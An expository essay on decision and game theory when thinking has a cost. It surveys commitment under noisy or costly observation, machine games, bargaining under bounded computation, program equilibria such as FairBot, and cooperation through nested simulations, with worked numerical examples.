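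Yudkowsky remained unconvinced. Timeless decision theory needs very little computing power for simple problems, and an agent too weak for even that can't use the theory at all. Yudkowsky saw the contest as being over which choice depends on which, and thought it would be odd if agents competed to be stupider.

The two-firm example suggests that the principle needs qualifying. The second firm can always ignore what it sees, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but this helps only if the first firm expects it to. Extra computing power does no harm to an agent that can convince others it won't react to what it computes. Dai's second objection is that an agent with more computing power may be unable to convince a weaker opponent of this.

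Another commenter gave the counterexamples that Yudkowsky had asked for. In war, a side that knows the enemy's plans and keeps its own secret has an advantage. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure of the fair price, each may prefer the other to name a figure first. Going second helps here for a different reason than in war, because the first offer also reveals something about what the goods are worth.

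Dai agreed and added rock-paper-scissors as an example. Yudkowsky suggested that a player might get logically first even there, by deciding in advance on a rule such as "rock if you play scissors". But following the rule requires predicting the other player's throw, and Dai pointed out that the other player could base it on a calculation too large for the first player to carry out, using an enormous number of digits of pi. Yudkowsky then asked about a tournament between programs that have exactly equal computing power, can read each other's code and have no source of randomness while they run. Dai proposed giving each program a random starting number, which it would scramble repeatedly until its time had almost run out. It would then base its throw on the result. An opponent with the same amount of time can't finish this calculation early enough to use the answer.

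Dai also described a game in which computing the other's move hurts both players. Two agents who reason in similar but not identical ways play the Prisoner's Dilemma one after the other. As long as the second agent is uncertain what the first will do, its own choice is evidence about the first's, which gives it a reason to cooperate. But if the second agent has enough computing power to simulate the first completely, it becomes certain of the first's move. Its own choice is then no longer evidence, so it refuses to cooperate. The first agent expects this and refuses too, and with the payoffs above, each gets 1 instead of 5. A reader asked how the weaker agent could foresee what the stronger one would do. Another comment gave part of the answer, which is that one can often prove general facts about a program without running it.

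Dai thought the second agent might do better if it didn't try to be as accurate as possible. But in Dai's updateless theory, a separate component handles mathematical questions, and the agent can't choose how much that component computes. Dai added this to a list of unsolved problems.

### Commitments that are hard to observe

In the examples so far, followers see or predict the leader's move perfectly, but real predictions contain errors and take effort. Economists have studied both complications for commitments that the follower observes, and the first results were unfavorable to leaders. Bagwell argued in *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

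In the example of the two firms, suppose the second is certain that the first will expand, but its report of the first firm's output is wrong one time in a hundred. If the report shows normal output, the second firm will conclude that the report is wrong and cut back anyway. But then the first firm would get 10 instead of 7 by producing normally, so there is no equilibrium in which it is certain to expand. There is an equilibrium in which both firms produce normally and the second dismisses any report of expansion as an error. The first firm can still commit itself to expanding, but this won't change what the second firm does.

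Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. If these are allowed and the noise is small, one of them is always close to the result under perfect observation. Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998) analysed an example with a similar market. With 1% noise, the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of normal output is then as likely to be false as true, which in this example leaves the follower indifferent between her two replies. She always gives way when the report says that he has expanded, and she gives way after about 49% of reports of normal output, which is just often enough to make the leader indifferent too.

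Huck and Müller then tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. Each version of the game had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

| Wrong signals | Leaders who expanded in round 1 | Leaders who expanded in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

At 10% noise, the first round seems to support Bagwell, but in both noisy versions the leaders learned to use their advantage. Huck and Müller attribute the lack of improvement without noise mainly to boredom, since some students seemed to change their moves just for variety. Five rounds with students aren't enough to establish how firms behave, but they are evidence against the idea that a little noise makes a commitment worthless.

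Noise would do less harm in Chicken than in the market. Even when neither driver can see the other's move, it is an equilibrium for the leader to go straight and the follower to swerve, so this remains an equilibrium if the follower ignores a noisy signal. The opposite outcome, in which the leader swerves, also remains an equilibrium. A leader whose commitment the follower sees only imperfectly can therefore still get the payoff of 4, but he can no longer be sure of it.

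A similar problem arises when the follower has to pay to observe the leader's move. Vardy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, showed that the leader's advantage then disappears in every equilibrium in which neither player randomises, however small the cost. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain that a follower never pays to observe a move she can already work out, and if she doesn't look, the leader has no reason to make a move meant to influence her. The advantage can return here too if the players randomise. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found such an equilibrium for a contest in which the follower chooses how accurate an observation to buy.

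The results about observation costs matter for logical time because working out another agent's choice usually takes computation, which is a kind of observation cost. If the buyer would need an evening to learn whether the negotiator has committed herself, and he is already certain of what she will do, he won't spend the evening, so her commitment has no influence on him.

That certainty is the weak point of the argument, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer. A follower who has any doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs will pay something to see what the leader did, so a commitment can influence the follower again. Morgan and Vardy (2013) reached a compatible result. When players are fully rational, a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs in many standard games as if the follower couldn't observe at all. But commitment regains its value if players sometimes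 make mistakes, and make those with larger losses less often than those with smaller ones.

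## What changes in a game when thinking has a price?

A follower who has to pay to see the leader's move may decide not to look. Most other thinking also uses up time or money, so even an agent that nobody predicts has a reason to stop. A separate reason to stop is that others may foresee what the agent will work out and treat it differently. The supplier's negotiator might go to bed early to save effort because she is tired, or to protect her position because the buyer would exploit what she might otherwise have worked out.

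In the forum thread *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?*, someone complained that updateless decision theory neglects the question "how much should I think before I act?", which matters because deliberation has an opportunity cost. The reply was that the main difficulty is instead that thinking longer improves an agent's decisions but gives it less control over those who predict it.

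*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the usual rule, which goes back to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, for when an agent on its own should stop computing. The value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to the decision, minus its cost, and the agent stops when no further computation has a positive value. The rule assumes that computations "have no external effects". This assumption can fail in a game, because the other players may know what thinking costs the agent and respond to that.

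### Games in which the players choose machines

Halpern and Pass (2014) developed a general theory of such games in *Algorithmic Rationality*. In a machine game, chance first gives each player a type, which is the player's private information, with probabilities that all the players know. Each player chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, which reads the type and outputs an action. Every machine has a complexity on every input, such as its running time, memory use or code length. Player *i*'s utility is a function *u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*) of all the players' types *t*, actions *a* and complexities *c*, so a player may care about the speed of a rival's machine as well as her own. Nash equilibrium is defined as before, with machines as the strategies.

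When computation reduces a player's payoff, her best choice can change, even in a game with one player. Suppose she receives a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one loses 1,000, and passing earns 1. If computation didn't affect her payoff, she should always work out the answer. Halpern and Pass suppose that any computation long enough to test the number reduces her payoff by 2. Working out the correct answer then leaves her with 0, so she should pass.

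Yet if the number is prime, the best machine for it is one that prints "prime" without computing anything, which would earn her the full 2. She can't know that this machine is best without doing the computation it skips. In an ordinary game, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each type that might occur, but this is not necessarily true in a machine game. It therefore matters whether the player picks her machine before or after she sees the number. Halpern and Pass let her pick it before. Fast tests for primes exist, but the same point holds for any question that takes substantial computation to answer.

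### Rock-paper-scissors without an equilibrium

A two-player game can lose all its equilibria when computation reduces the players' payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same throw and 2 for using one that randomises. Against any given opponent, some fixed throw does at least as well as any mixture before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller by 1. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both throws are fixed, at least one player could do better with a different throw.

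The same thing happens if only steps after the first 10,000 reduce a player's payoff. A machine that tosses a coin *k* times has 2ᵏ equally likely results, and 2ᵏ is never divisible by 3, so no machine with a time limit can produce a probability of exactly 1/3. But a machine can toss coins for 10,000 steps and throw rock in the very rare case that it still has no result. If both players use this machine, neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

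Halpern and Pass proved that an exact equilibrium exists under either of two conditions:

- Computation doesn't affect anyone's payoff, there are finitely many types and actions, and a program can calculate the game's payoffs and probabilities.
- Computation has a price, but the players can choose at random, free of charge, from a finite set of machines that don't randomise themselves.

The assumption that randomizing takes no extra computation is less strange than it sounds, because we can interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about which machine she has. Under that interpretation, no player has to randomize.

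A player also needs to be only unpredictable enough that predicting her next move takes more computation than her opponent is willing to do. Halpern and Pass describe a tennis player who serves left or right by a rule that expands a few truly random choices into a long sequence that looks random. The receiver could try to work out the rule, but the effort would outweigh the points he would win, so he doesn't try.

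Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, found that small differences in computing power can matter greatly. Each of their players commits to endlessly repeating a fixed cycle of moves, and more powerful players have longer cycles. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both cycles have the same length, each player can answer the other's sequence with one that wins every round, so no pair of sequences is stable. If one cycle is a round longer, each move in one cycle eventually meets every move in the other equally often. Only the share of heads in each cycle then matters, and very powerful players can come as close to equilibrium as they like.

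This assumes that players must use all their power. Yudkowsky argued that an agent with more computing power can always use less of it. If players in this game may do so by choosing shorter cycles, there is no equilibrium. The stronger player can match the weaker one's cycle and win every round, but the weaker player could always do better by changing sequence.

### The value of computational information

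A safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. People would pay to learn the first 20. Yet according to the standard theory of information, this hint is worth nothing to a person who wants to know the secret, because the digits don't change the probability of any possible secret. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, explain why the hint is valuable. If the person has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, her chance of opening the safe without the hint is one in 2²⁰, and her expected gain is about 95 cents. With the hint, she has time to try every remaining combination, so she is certain to open it.

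Their measure compares the best machine she could choose after hearing the answer *q* to some question with the best she could choose without it:

Value = Σ P(*q*) max EU(*M* | *q*) − max EU(*M*)

The sum is over the possible answers, and each maximum is over the machines *M* available to her. EU is expected utility after subtracting the cost of computing. Halpern and Pass represent logical uncertainty by giving some probability to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. They have to do this to apply the formula to questions such as whether a number is prime.

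The formula compares the same two quantities as Good's theorem, with machines in place of acts, so the value is never negative for an agent on its own. But the formula leaves out other people's reactions, so it misses how a shortcut for predicting the buyer could harm the negotiator.

Using information can also take work. Suppose a person gets $100 for correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. She can find it with seven yes-or-no questions, so talking to someone who will answer them raises her expected gain from $1 to $100. If the informant will reveal the number only to someone who can factor the product of two huge primes, the conversation adds almost nothing to her expected gain.

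### Memory costs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In other games, a price on thinking helps the players because it changes what each expects of the other. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each −3, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. If thinking is free, both players defect in the last round. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, so they defect there too, and by the same reasoning they defect from the start.

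Now suppose that using memory lowers a machine's payoff. Each machine receives the other's last move as input, so it can play tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move) without memory. The best reply to tit for tat would otherwise be to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2, but a machine needs memory to count the rounds. If there are 20 rounds and payoffs shrink by 10% per round, the gain is worth about 0.24 at the start. If using memory lowers the payoff by 0.25, it's an equilibrium for both machines to play tit for tat.

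If using memory reduces only one player's payoff, that player still plays tit for tat, and the other defects only in the last round. Both do far better than they would if neither were penalized for using memory. The penalty works like a commitment. It keeps a player from making a calculation that would destroy the cooperation, and it helps her because the other player knows about it.

When the game has no last round, memory costs can harm cooperation instead. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) studied players who choose simple machines to play for them. A player's utility is her average payoff per round minus an amount λ for each of her machine's internal states. The best-known cooperative strategy, grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. It needs one state for cooperating and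 another for punishing. If both players use it, neither ever enters the punishing state, so each can gain λ by removing it, but then nothing deters the other player from defecting.

Cooperation can survive if the players use every state they pay for. They can do this with a password: both defect for the first *N* rounds and cooperate afterwards, and a machine that sees the wrong move goes back to the start. Write *R* for the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *T* for defecting against a cooperator. Muhammad and Joseph proved that lasting cooperation is possible in equilibrium exactly when λ is no higher than the largest value, over all whole numbers *N* from 1 up, of

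[*N*(*R* − *P*) − (*T* − *R*)] / [*N*(*N* + 1)]

With the payoffs in Dai's game of "stupid winners" (*R* = 5, *P* = 1, *T* = 6), one round of password is best and the limit on λ is 1.5. A player with the two-state password machine gets 5 − 2λ. If she always defected instead, her payoffs would alternate between 1 and 6, averaging 3.5. She would need only one state, so she would get 3.5 − λ, which is better only if λ is above 1.5.

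However, this works only if the players choose their machines once and for all. After the password, a player who could choose again would switch to a simpler machine that always cooperates. Muhammad and Joseph showed that if players may replace their machines during play, any positive charge rules out lasting cooperation. A player who keeps checking whether each part of her policy is still worth running ends up discarding the parts that deterred the other player from defecting.

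### Bargaining over problems too hard to solve

In a machine game, players know what resources each machine uses and how well it performs. *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (Larson and Sandholm, 2000) models bargaining between agents who are unsure how much a computation will achieve. Its example is two delivery companies that could save mileage by pooling their vehicles and orders. Their separate routing problems and the joint one are all too hard to solve perfectly, so the companies use algorithms that always have some plan ready and improve it as they run. Computing costs no money, but there is a deadline, so every step spent on one problem leaves less time for the others.

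1. For each of the three problems, the companies have a performance profile tree, based on records of earlier runs. A node at depth *t* represents the value of the plan after *t* steps, and each branch has a probability. Two runs that reached the same value by different routes can be at different nodes, so a company can use the whole history of a run to forecast its progress.
2. At every step, each company chooses whether to work on its own problem, the other company's or the joint one. Neither sees what the other does.
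3. At the deadline, one company makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is the amount the other will receive if they pool.
4. If the other accepts, it gets that amount and the proposer keeps the rest of the value of its joint plan. If it refuses, each company falls back on the plan it has for its own problem.

Whatever the proposer does, a company that knows it will receive the offer does best to spend every step on its own problem and accept any offer at least as good as its fallback. If everyone can predict exactly how the algorithms will progress, the proposer doesn't split its time either. Suppose it could reach a joint plan worth 20 or a plan of its own worth 9, and the receiver will have a fallback of 8. The proposer should work only on the joint plan, because it can offer 8 and keep 12. If the joint plan would be worth only 16, the proposer would keep just 8, so it should work on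 its own problem and let the bargaining fail.

When progress is uncertain, the proposer may have reason to work on the receiver's problem. Suppose the proposer's joint plan is worth 20 and its own fallback is worth 3. The receiver's fallback is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10, depending on how well the algorithm handles the receiver's orders.

| What the proposer does | Gets if the fallback is 4 | Gets if the fallback is 10 | Average |
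|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 4 | 16 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Offers 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Works out the fallback and offers exactly that | 16 | 10 | 13 |

The proposer gains 3 by knowing the fallback, so it should spend steps on the receiver's routes if that makes its joint plan worse by less than 3. Larson and Sandholm give an algorithm that finds the proposer's best strategy by working backwards from the deadline. The proposer may switch between the three problems several times.

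The receiver benefits when the proposer expects it to compute, because computing improves the receiver's fallback and the proposer then has to offer more. In Chicken, the other side's expectation that a player will compute has the opposite effect.

Larson and Sandholm also considered companies that don't know in advance which of them will make the offer. They concluded that in some cases the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random what to compute. In their example, as in Matching Pennies, one company wants to divide its time as its rival does, and the rival wants to do the opposite. But the inequalities that define the example can all hold only as equalities. Both companies are then indifferent, and there are also equilibria without randomising, so the example doesn't prove the claim.

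### When others use or pay for the thinking time

In chess with clocks, only the player to move loses time, but both players can think. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) gives an example in which the player to move has four periods on her clock and needs two to prepare an attack. Her opponent needs four units of preparation to find the defence. He gains one unit for each period she thinks and one more on his own turn. If she attacks after two periods, he has only three units and she gets a payoff of 1. If she waits for a third, he finds the defence and she gets nothing. She should therefore stop with half her time unused, because her opponent uses the same time to prepare. This is true even though nobody has predicted her and thinking uses up nothing except time on her clock.

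Sometimes the party that decides how much to compute charges someone else for it. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied companies that sell access to language models and charge for the computation behind each answer. In their example, a provider can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1, and it charges the user its costs plus 25%. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user, so the cheaper answer creates $1.15 of value for user and provider together, and the more expensive one only $0.80. But the provider earns about 6 cents on the first and 25 cents on the second, and its only competitor is so much worse that the user stays either way. The provider therefore chooses the second and computes too much. In experiments with openly available models, the researchers found losses of up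 to 19% from such incentives.

### Payoffs that shrink with every step

If two programs can read each other's code, each may try to simulate the other, and neither may ever finish. Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced equilibria between such programs, avoided this by banning loops. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, allows any program but multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ if her program takes *t* steps, where δ is slightly less than 1. A player whose program never stops gets nothing. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a million steps reduce the payoff by about a millionth, and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63%.

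Fortnow proved a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Each player has a floor, the most she can guarantee herself if the other player sees her action and replies to hurt her. The theorem assumes that payoffs are never negative and that each player can get more than her floor. It considers any pattern of play that gives each player at least her floor on average, including patterns in which the players coordinate their random choices. For δ close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium with average payoffs as close as one likes to those of the pattern.

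In Chicken, the lowest payoff a driver can be held to is 1, so both drivers can swerve in equilibrium and get almost 3 each, which is impossible in the ordinary game. Each driver submits a program that reads the other's code. If that code matches what the equilibrium prescribes, the program swerves. If not, it simulates the other program to find its move and then goes straight, which leaves the other driver with at most 1. To let the players coordinate random choices, each program contains a random string, and the two strings together determine both moves. Neither player can bias the result by changing her own string.

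The requirement that players could get more than their floor is there because time spent computing reduces their payoffs. In one of Fortnow's examples, a player has a move that always gives her 1, and no outcome gives her more. The players can't sustain an arrangement that depends on her program checking the other's code, because the check takes a few steps and she would do slightly better by making that move at once. Similarly, when observation reduces a player's payoff, she won't look unless looking can improve her own result.

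Discounting can also create an equilibrium where the ordinary game has none. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins $100 or the players split it if they tie. Without discounting there is no equilibrium, because a player can always name a larger number. In Fortnow's discounted version, each program names 1 if the other's code is as expected. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and names a number one larger. Each player gets almost $50. In chess, discounting makes perfect play a bad strategy unless there is a quick way to find it, because searching the whole game would take so long that resigning at once would give a higher payoff. Fortnow expects the equilibrium to look more like real chess, with a limited search followed by a judgement of the position, but did not prove this.

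### Deciding how long to decide

The players in all these models start with knowledge that a real agent would have to work out. In a machine game, they know the probabilities of the types and how much using each machine would lower their payoff. As Halpern and Pass acknowledge, the work of finding the best machine doesn't lower it. Larson and Sandholm's companies have the same performance profile trees and know that they do. Even with this knowledge, if every node has two branches and there are ten steps, the bound on the time needed to find the proposer's strategy is of the order of 8¹⁰⁰, and none of that time counts against the proposer's payoff. Fortnow's players know the game they are in and which program to expect, and no player in any of these models has to decide how long to think about which model to use.

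One could charge for these decisions too, but an agent would then have to decide how much computation to use on deciding, and so on without end. The economist Reinhard Selten made this point in 2001 when he wrote that "the activity of optimizing cannot optimize its own procedure" (quoted in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, 2026).

Even the first step of this regress can be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company that has a few hours at night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. With six hours, its best plan is to spend them all on the third city, which saves 4. Even if the company knows exactly what each hour will achieve, dividing the time well is in general at least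 as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Dividing the time becomes easy if each additional hour on a city saves less than the one before.

Several approaches stop the regress early, but each leaves something for an outsider to decide. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's model of players who reason about each other's reasoning. A player stops when the effort of one more level would outweigh the gain, but a researcher has to estimate that effort from data. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues describe an agent that inspects its options in random order and takes the first that passes a test. The agent never optimises its own search, but somebody has to set how strict the test is. Halpern and Pass suggest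 starting a player with a few machines that she understands, one of which searches for more machines. She can stop and act whenever the ones she has seem good enough.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) have the designer choose when the agent stops computing, so the agent doesn't have to justify its stopping point. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is the best its hardware can run across the situations it is likely to meet, whether or not each computation was worth the time it took. Against opponents that predict the agent, the designer's choice also acts as a commitment. But a designer who first studies the likely opponents has the same problem as someone who picks Yudkowsky's cardboard after working out how the other programs will respond.

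## Do agents that simulate each other play an iterated game?

In an iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly, and each can base a move on how the other has moved before. According to abramdemski, two agents who meet only once also have earlier rounds to go by if they reason about each other. Each bases its forecasts on smaller or less thought-out versions of the game, which are logically earlier than the real one and so can serve as its earlier rounds.

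If this is right, agents can use strategies for iterated games in a game they play only once. Suppose two agents each have an hour to think before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each can work out what both would do after one minute of thought, then after two minutes, and so on. An agent playing tit for tat cooperates in the one-minute version, and in each longer version it copies what the other agent did in the previous one. If both do this, they cooperate in every version, including the real one.

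### What the argument takes for granted

In an ordinary iterated game, both players remember the same rounds. When agents simulate each other, nobody has played the earlier rounds, so each agent has to compute them, and two agents may compute different ones. One might simulate versions of the game with half the thinking time, while the other simulates versions with smaller stakes. Each would then respond to a history that the other doesn't recognise.

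A commenter on abramdemski's post asked why agents couldn't learn from repeated play but forget the individual rounds, which would rule out strategies like tit for tat. The reply was that any agent that learns from earlier rounds already depends on them. In Chicken, for example, a learning method could check whether going straight teaches the other driver to swerve, and settle on going straight if it does. Dranorter thought the distinction between learning from rounds and remembering them had some merit, because an agent could calculate its opponent's exact behaviour and refuse to look at parts of it. But if agents can forget different things at every step, the game no longer has well-defined rounds.

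The agents in the earlier versions must also care about the later ones. In an ordinary iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates now because defecting would lower her later payoffs. An agent that has thought for one minute has no such reason unless it cares about what happens after an hour of thought. According to abramdemski, agents that use logical inductors learn from the smaller cases but consider only the payoff of the decision in front of them, and they end up more or less in correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players respond to signals, as drivers respond to traffic lights, and nobody gains by ignoring the signal. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. An agent that merely learns from earlier cases will therefore defect. To cooperate, it has to choose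 a policy for all the cases together, because the other agent learns from them too.

Finally, an agent must not know that it is in the last round. If both agents know that the real game takes place after exactly an hour, an agent that has thought for an hour has no later version to influence, so it defects. Expecting this, the version just before it defects too, and so on back to the version that has thought for the least time, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

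### Simulations within simulations

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a setting that meets all these conditions. Two computer agents are about to play a game. A device runs a simulation of their meeting, and both watch it before they act. Only the real agents' actions determine the payoffs, and every agent, simulated or real, cares only about those payoffs.

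A single simulation would not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents had no simulation to watch, an agent watching one would know that it was real. Its action could no longer influence the other agent, so it would defect. The simulated agents therefore have to watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. To keep this from going on forever, at each level the device runs the next simulation with probability *p* and otherwise fails.

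1. The device starts simulations inside simulations until it fails.
2. The agents at the deepest level act without having seen anything.
3. The agents one level up see those actions and then act. The next pair sees what happened at both levels below, and so on.
4. The real agents see everything that happened in the simulations. They then act and receive their payoffs.

The deepest simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of an iterated game, and the real agents' actions correspond to the last. Kovarik and colleagues proved that, for any number of players, any set of strategies gives the same average payoffs here as in an infinitely repeated game in which each round has *p* times the weight of the round before.

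The proof shows that each round has the same weight in both games. In the repeated game, with weights scaled to sum to 1, a round that comes after *t* earlier ones has weight *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*). In the simulation game, only the real round counts, and the probability that exactly *t* simulations come before it is also *p*ᵗ(1 − *p*). Players in both games see the same history before each move, so any strategy for one game is also a strategy for the other.

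The device also provides the memory, because both agents at a given level see the same record of everything below them. But they can't see how many levels are above them. Kovarik and colleagues calculated that an agent should give probability *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*) to being *n* levels away from reality, however many simulations it has watched. If *p* is 0.99, it should consider itself 1% likely to be real. The most common methods of assigning such probabilities agree here, because at most one pair of agents acts after watching any given number of simulations. Philosophers disagree about the probabilities when someone may face the same choice several times without remembering it.

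The most demanding assumption is that agents can't tell a simulation from reality. A person at a negotiating table would find it hard to believe that she was simulated, but a program receives only data, which could be the same in both cases. In one example, Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf and give her programs that choose the amounts. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her computer and donates what the top-level programs choose. Neither program has contact with the outside world, so neither can tell which run is real. If the programs had to make the payments from their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing copy of each bank's system. Kovarik and colleagues expect such simulations to become much harder to build as agents interact more with the world.

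### Cooperation in a game played once

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let mutual cooperation give each agent 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent 0. Suppose both agents play grim trigger, which here means that they cooperate unless they have seen a defection at a lower level. An agent that keeps to this gets 3. If it defects instead, there are two possibilities:

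- With probability 1 − *p* the agent is real, and it gets 5.
- With probability *p* it is in a simulation. The agents above it see the defection and defect too, so its real counterpart gets 1.

Defecting therefore yields 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, on average. This is no better than cooperating if *p* is at least 1/2. If *p* is 0.99, defecting yields only 1.04.

Tit for tat requires a higher probability because it resumes cooperating after the other agent cooperates. An agent can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 5/(1 + *p*). This is more than 3 if *p* is below 2/3, so two agents that play tit for tat are in equilibrium only if *p* is at least 2/3.

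### Programs that run their own simulations

Without a device that both can watch, each agent has to run its own simulations. This is possible in program games like Fortnow's, in which the players submit programs that can read or simulate each other. The obvious way to imitate tit for tat is to simulate the other program and copy what it does, but two programs that do this never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simple remedy, the ε-grounded FairBot:

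1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do what it does.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

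A program that always defects against FairBot gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. Cooperating yields 3, which is better if ε is below 1/2.

However, some programs that defect only occasionally can do better than cooperating even when ε is below 1/2. When ε is 0.4, always cooperating yields 3 and always defecting yields 2.6, but a program that defects at random one time in six averages about 3.02. FairBot simulates it with new random numbers, so FairBot's copied defections rarely coincide with the real ones. Occasional defection stops helping when ε is 1/3 or less. Tit for tat has the same threshold, since ε is the probability that the chain ends, which was 1 − *p* above. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5. With those payoffs, defecting gains 1 whatever the other player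 does, so randomising doesn't help, and cooperation is an equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3.

FairBot acts as if it remembered a previous round, but the two programs haven't played any rounds together. One may run a chain of three simulations while the other runs a chain of 200. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld called these simulated rounds "complete fiction" unless the programs share their random numbers. The mismatch is harmless when two FairBots meet, because every chain ends in cooperation, but it matters in other games.

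An iterated game also lets players experiment. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn FairBot 5 instead of 3. Oesterheld pointed out that a player using tit for tat could defect once, say in round 20, to see whether the other player responds. A program that acts only once would have to work out how the other program would respond to a defection, which is a logical counterfactual with all the problems described earlier.

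### Shared and separate random numbers

Oesterheld's method works only for strategies that depend on the other player's last move, so it doesn't work for grim trigger, which depends on the whole history. In a game with three players, an agent may also have to simulate two opponents. If each simulation starts two more with probability 1 − ε, the simulations multiply faster than they end. With ε at 0.01, the chance that the process ever stops is about 1%.

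Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by controlling the random numbers simulated programs receive. Each program has a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and its time step is how many come before the first one below ε. It then simulates every player at each earlier time step by removing numbers from the front of the list before passing it on. All its simulations end at the same number in the list, so they don't multiply without limit. If a program also stores results instead of recomputing them, its expected running time is finite.

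If all the players' programs receive the same list, they simulate the same rounds and can enforce cooperation as players can in a repeated game. If each has its own list, enforcement can fail. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector escapes with 14 and the others get nothing. The pirates can also hire lawyers. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates each hire one, everybody gets 9.

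With a shared list, the other two pirates foresee a defection together and both hire lawyers, so the defector gets 9 instead of 10. With separate lists, a pirate can defect 3/4 of the time so that each of the others predicts a defection at most 3/4 of the time. Their predictions are independent of each other and of what she actually does. Even if both always act on their predictions, they hire lawyers together in only 9/16 of cases, and she averages 10.75. If they punish her by defecting themselves, she still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, no programs that rely only on simulation can keep all three pirates cooperating, if the programs can't punish others by refusing to finish.

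In some games, one player's program should do all the simulating. Suppose Ann has $3, which she can keep or send to Ben. If she sends it, it doubles, and Ben can either be greedy and keep all $6 or be fair and return $4. Ben's program could always be fair, and Ann's could simulate it before deciding whether to send the money. One simulation wouldn't be enough. If Ben's program were greedy at random one time in four, it would pass the test 3/4 of the time and average $3 when it did, for an overall average of $2.25, which is more than the $2 a fair program earns. But if Ann's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, Ben can't gain by being greedy. The two programs cooperate even though Ben's doesn't look at anything and so has no earlier rounds.

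### Limits, costs and one-sided simulation

A known limit on the number of simulations can destroy cooperation. Suppose the joint device runs each further simulation with probability 0.8 but never goes more than three levels deep. Kovarik and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to a game with four rounds, weighted 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512. An agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation then unravels in the earlier rounds. An uncertain limit can be much less harmful. If a person has to pull a lever for each simulation and will lose patience at an unpredictable point, the result is a repeated game with different weights. Even a known limit allows cooperation in some other games.

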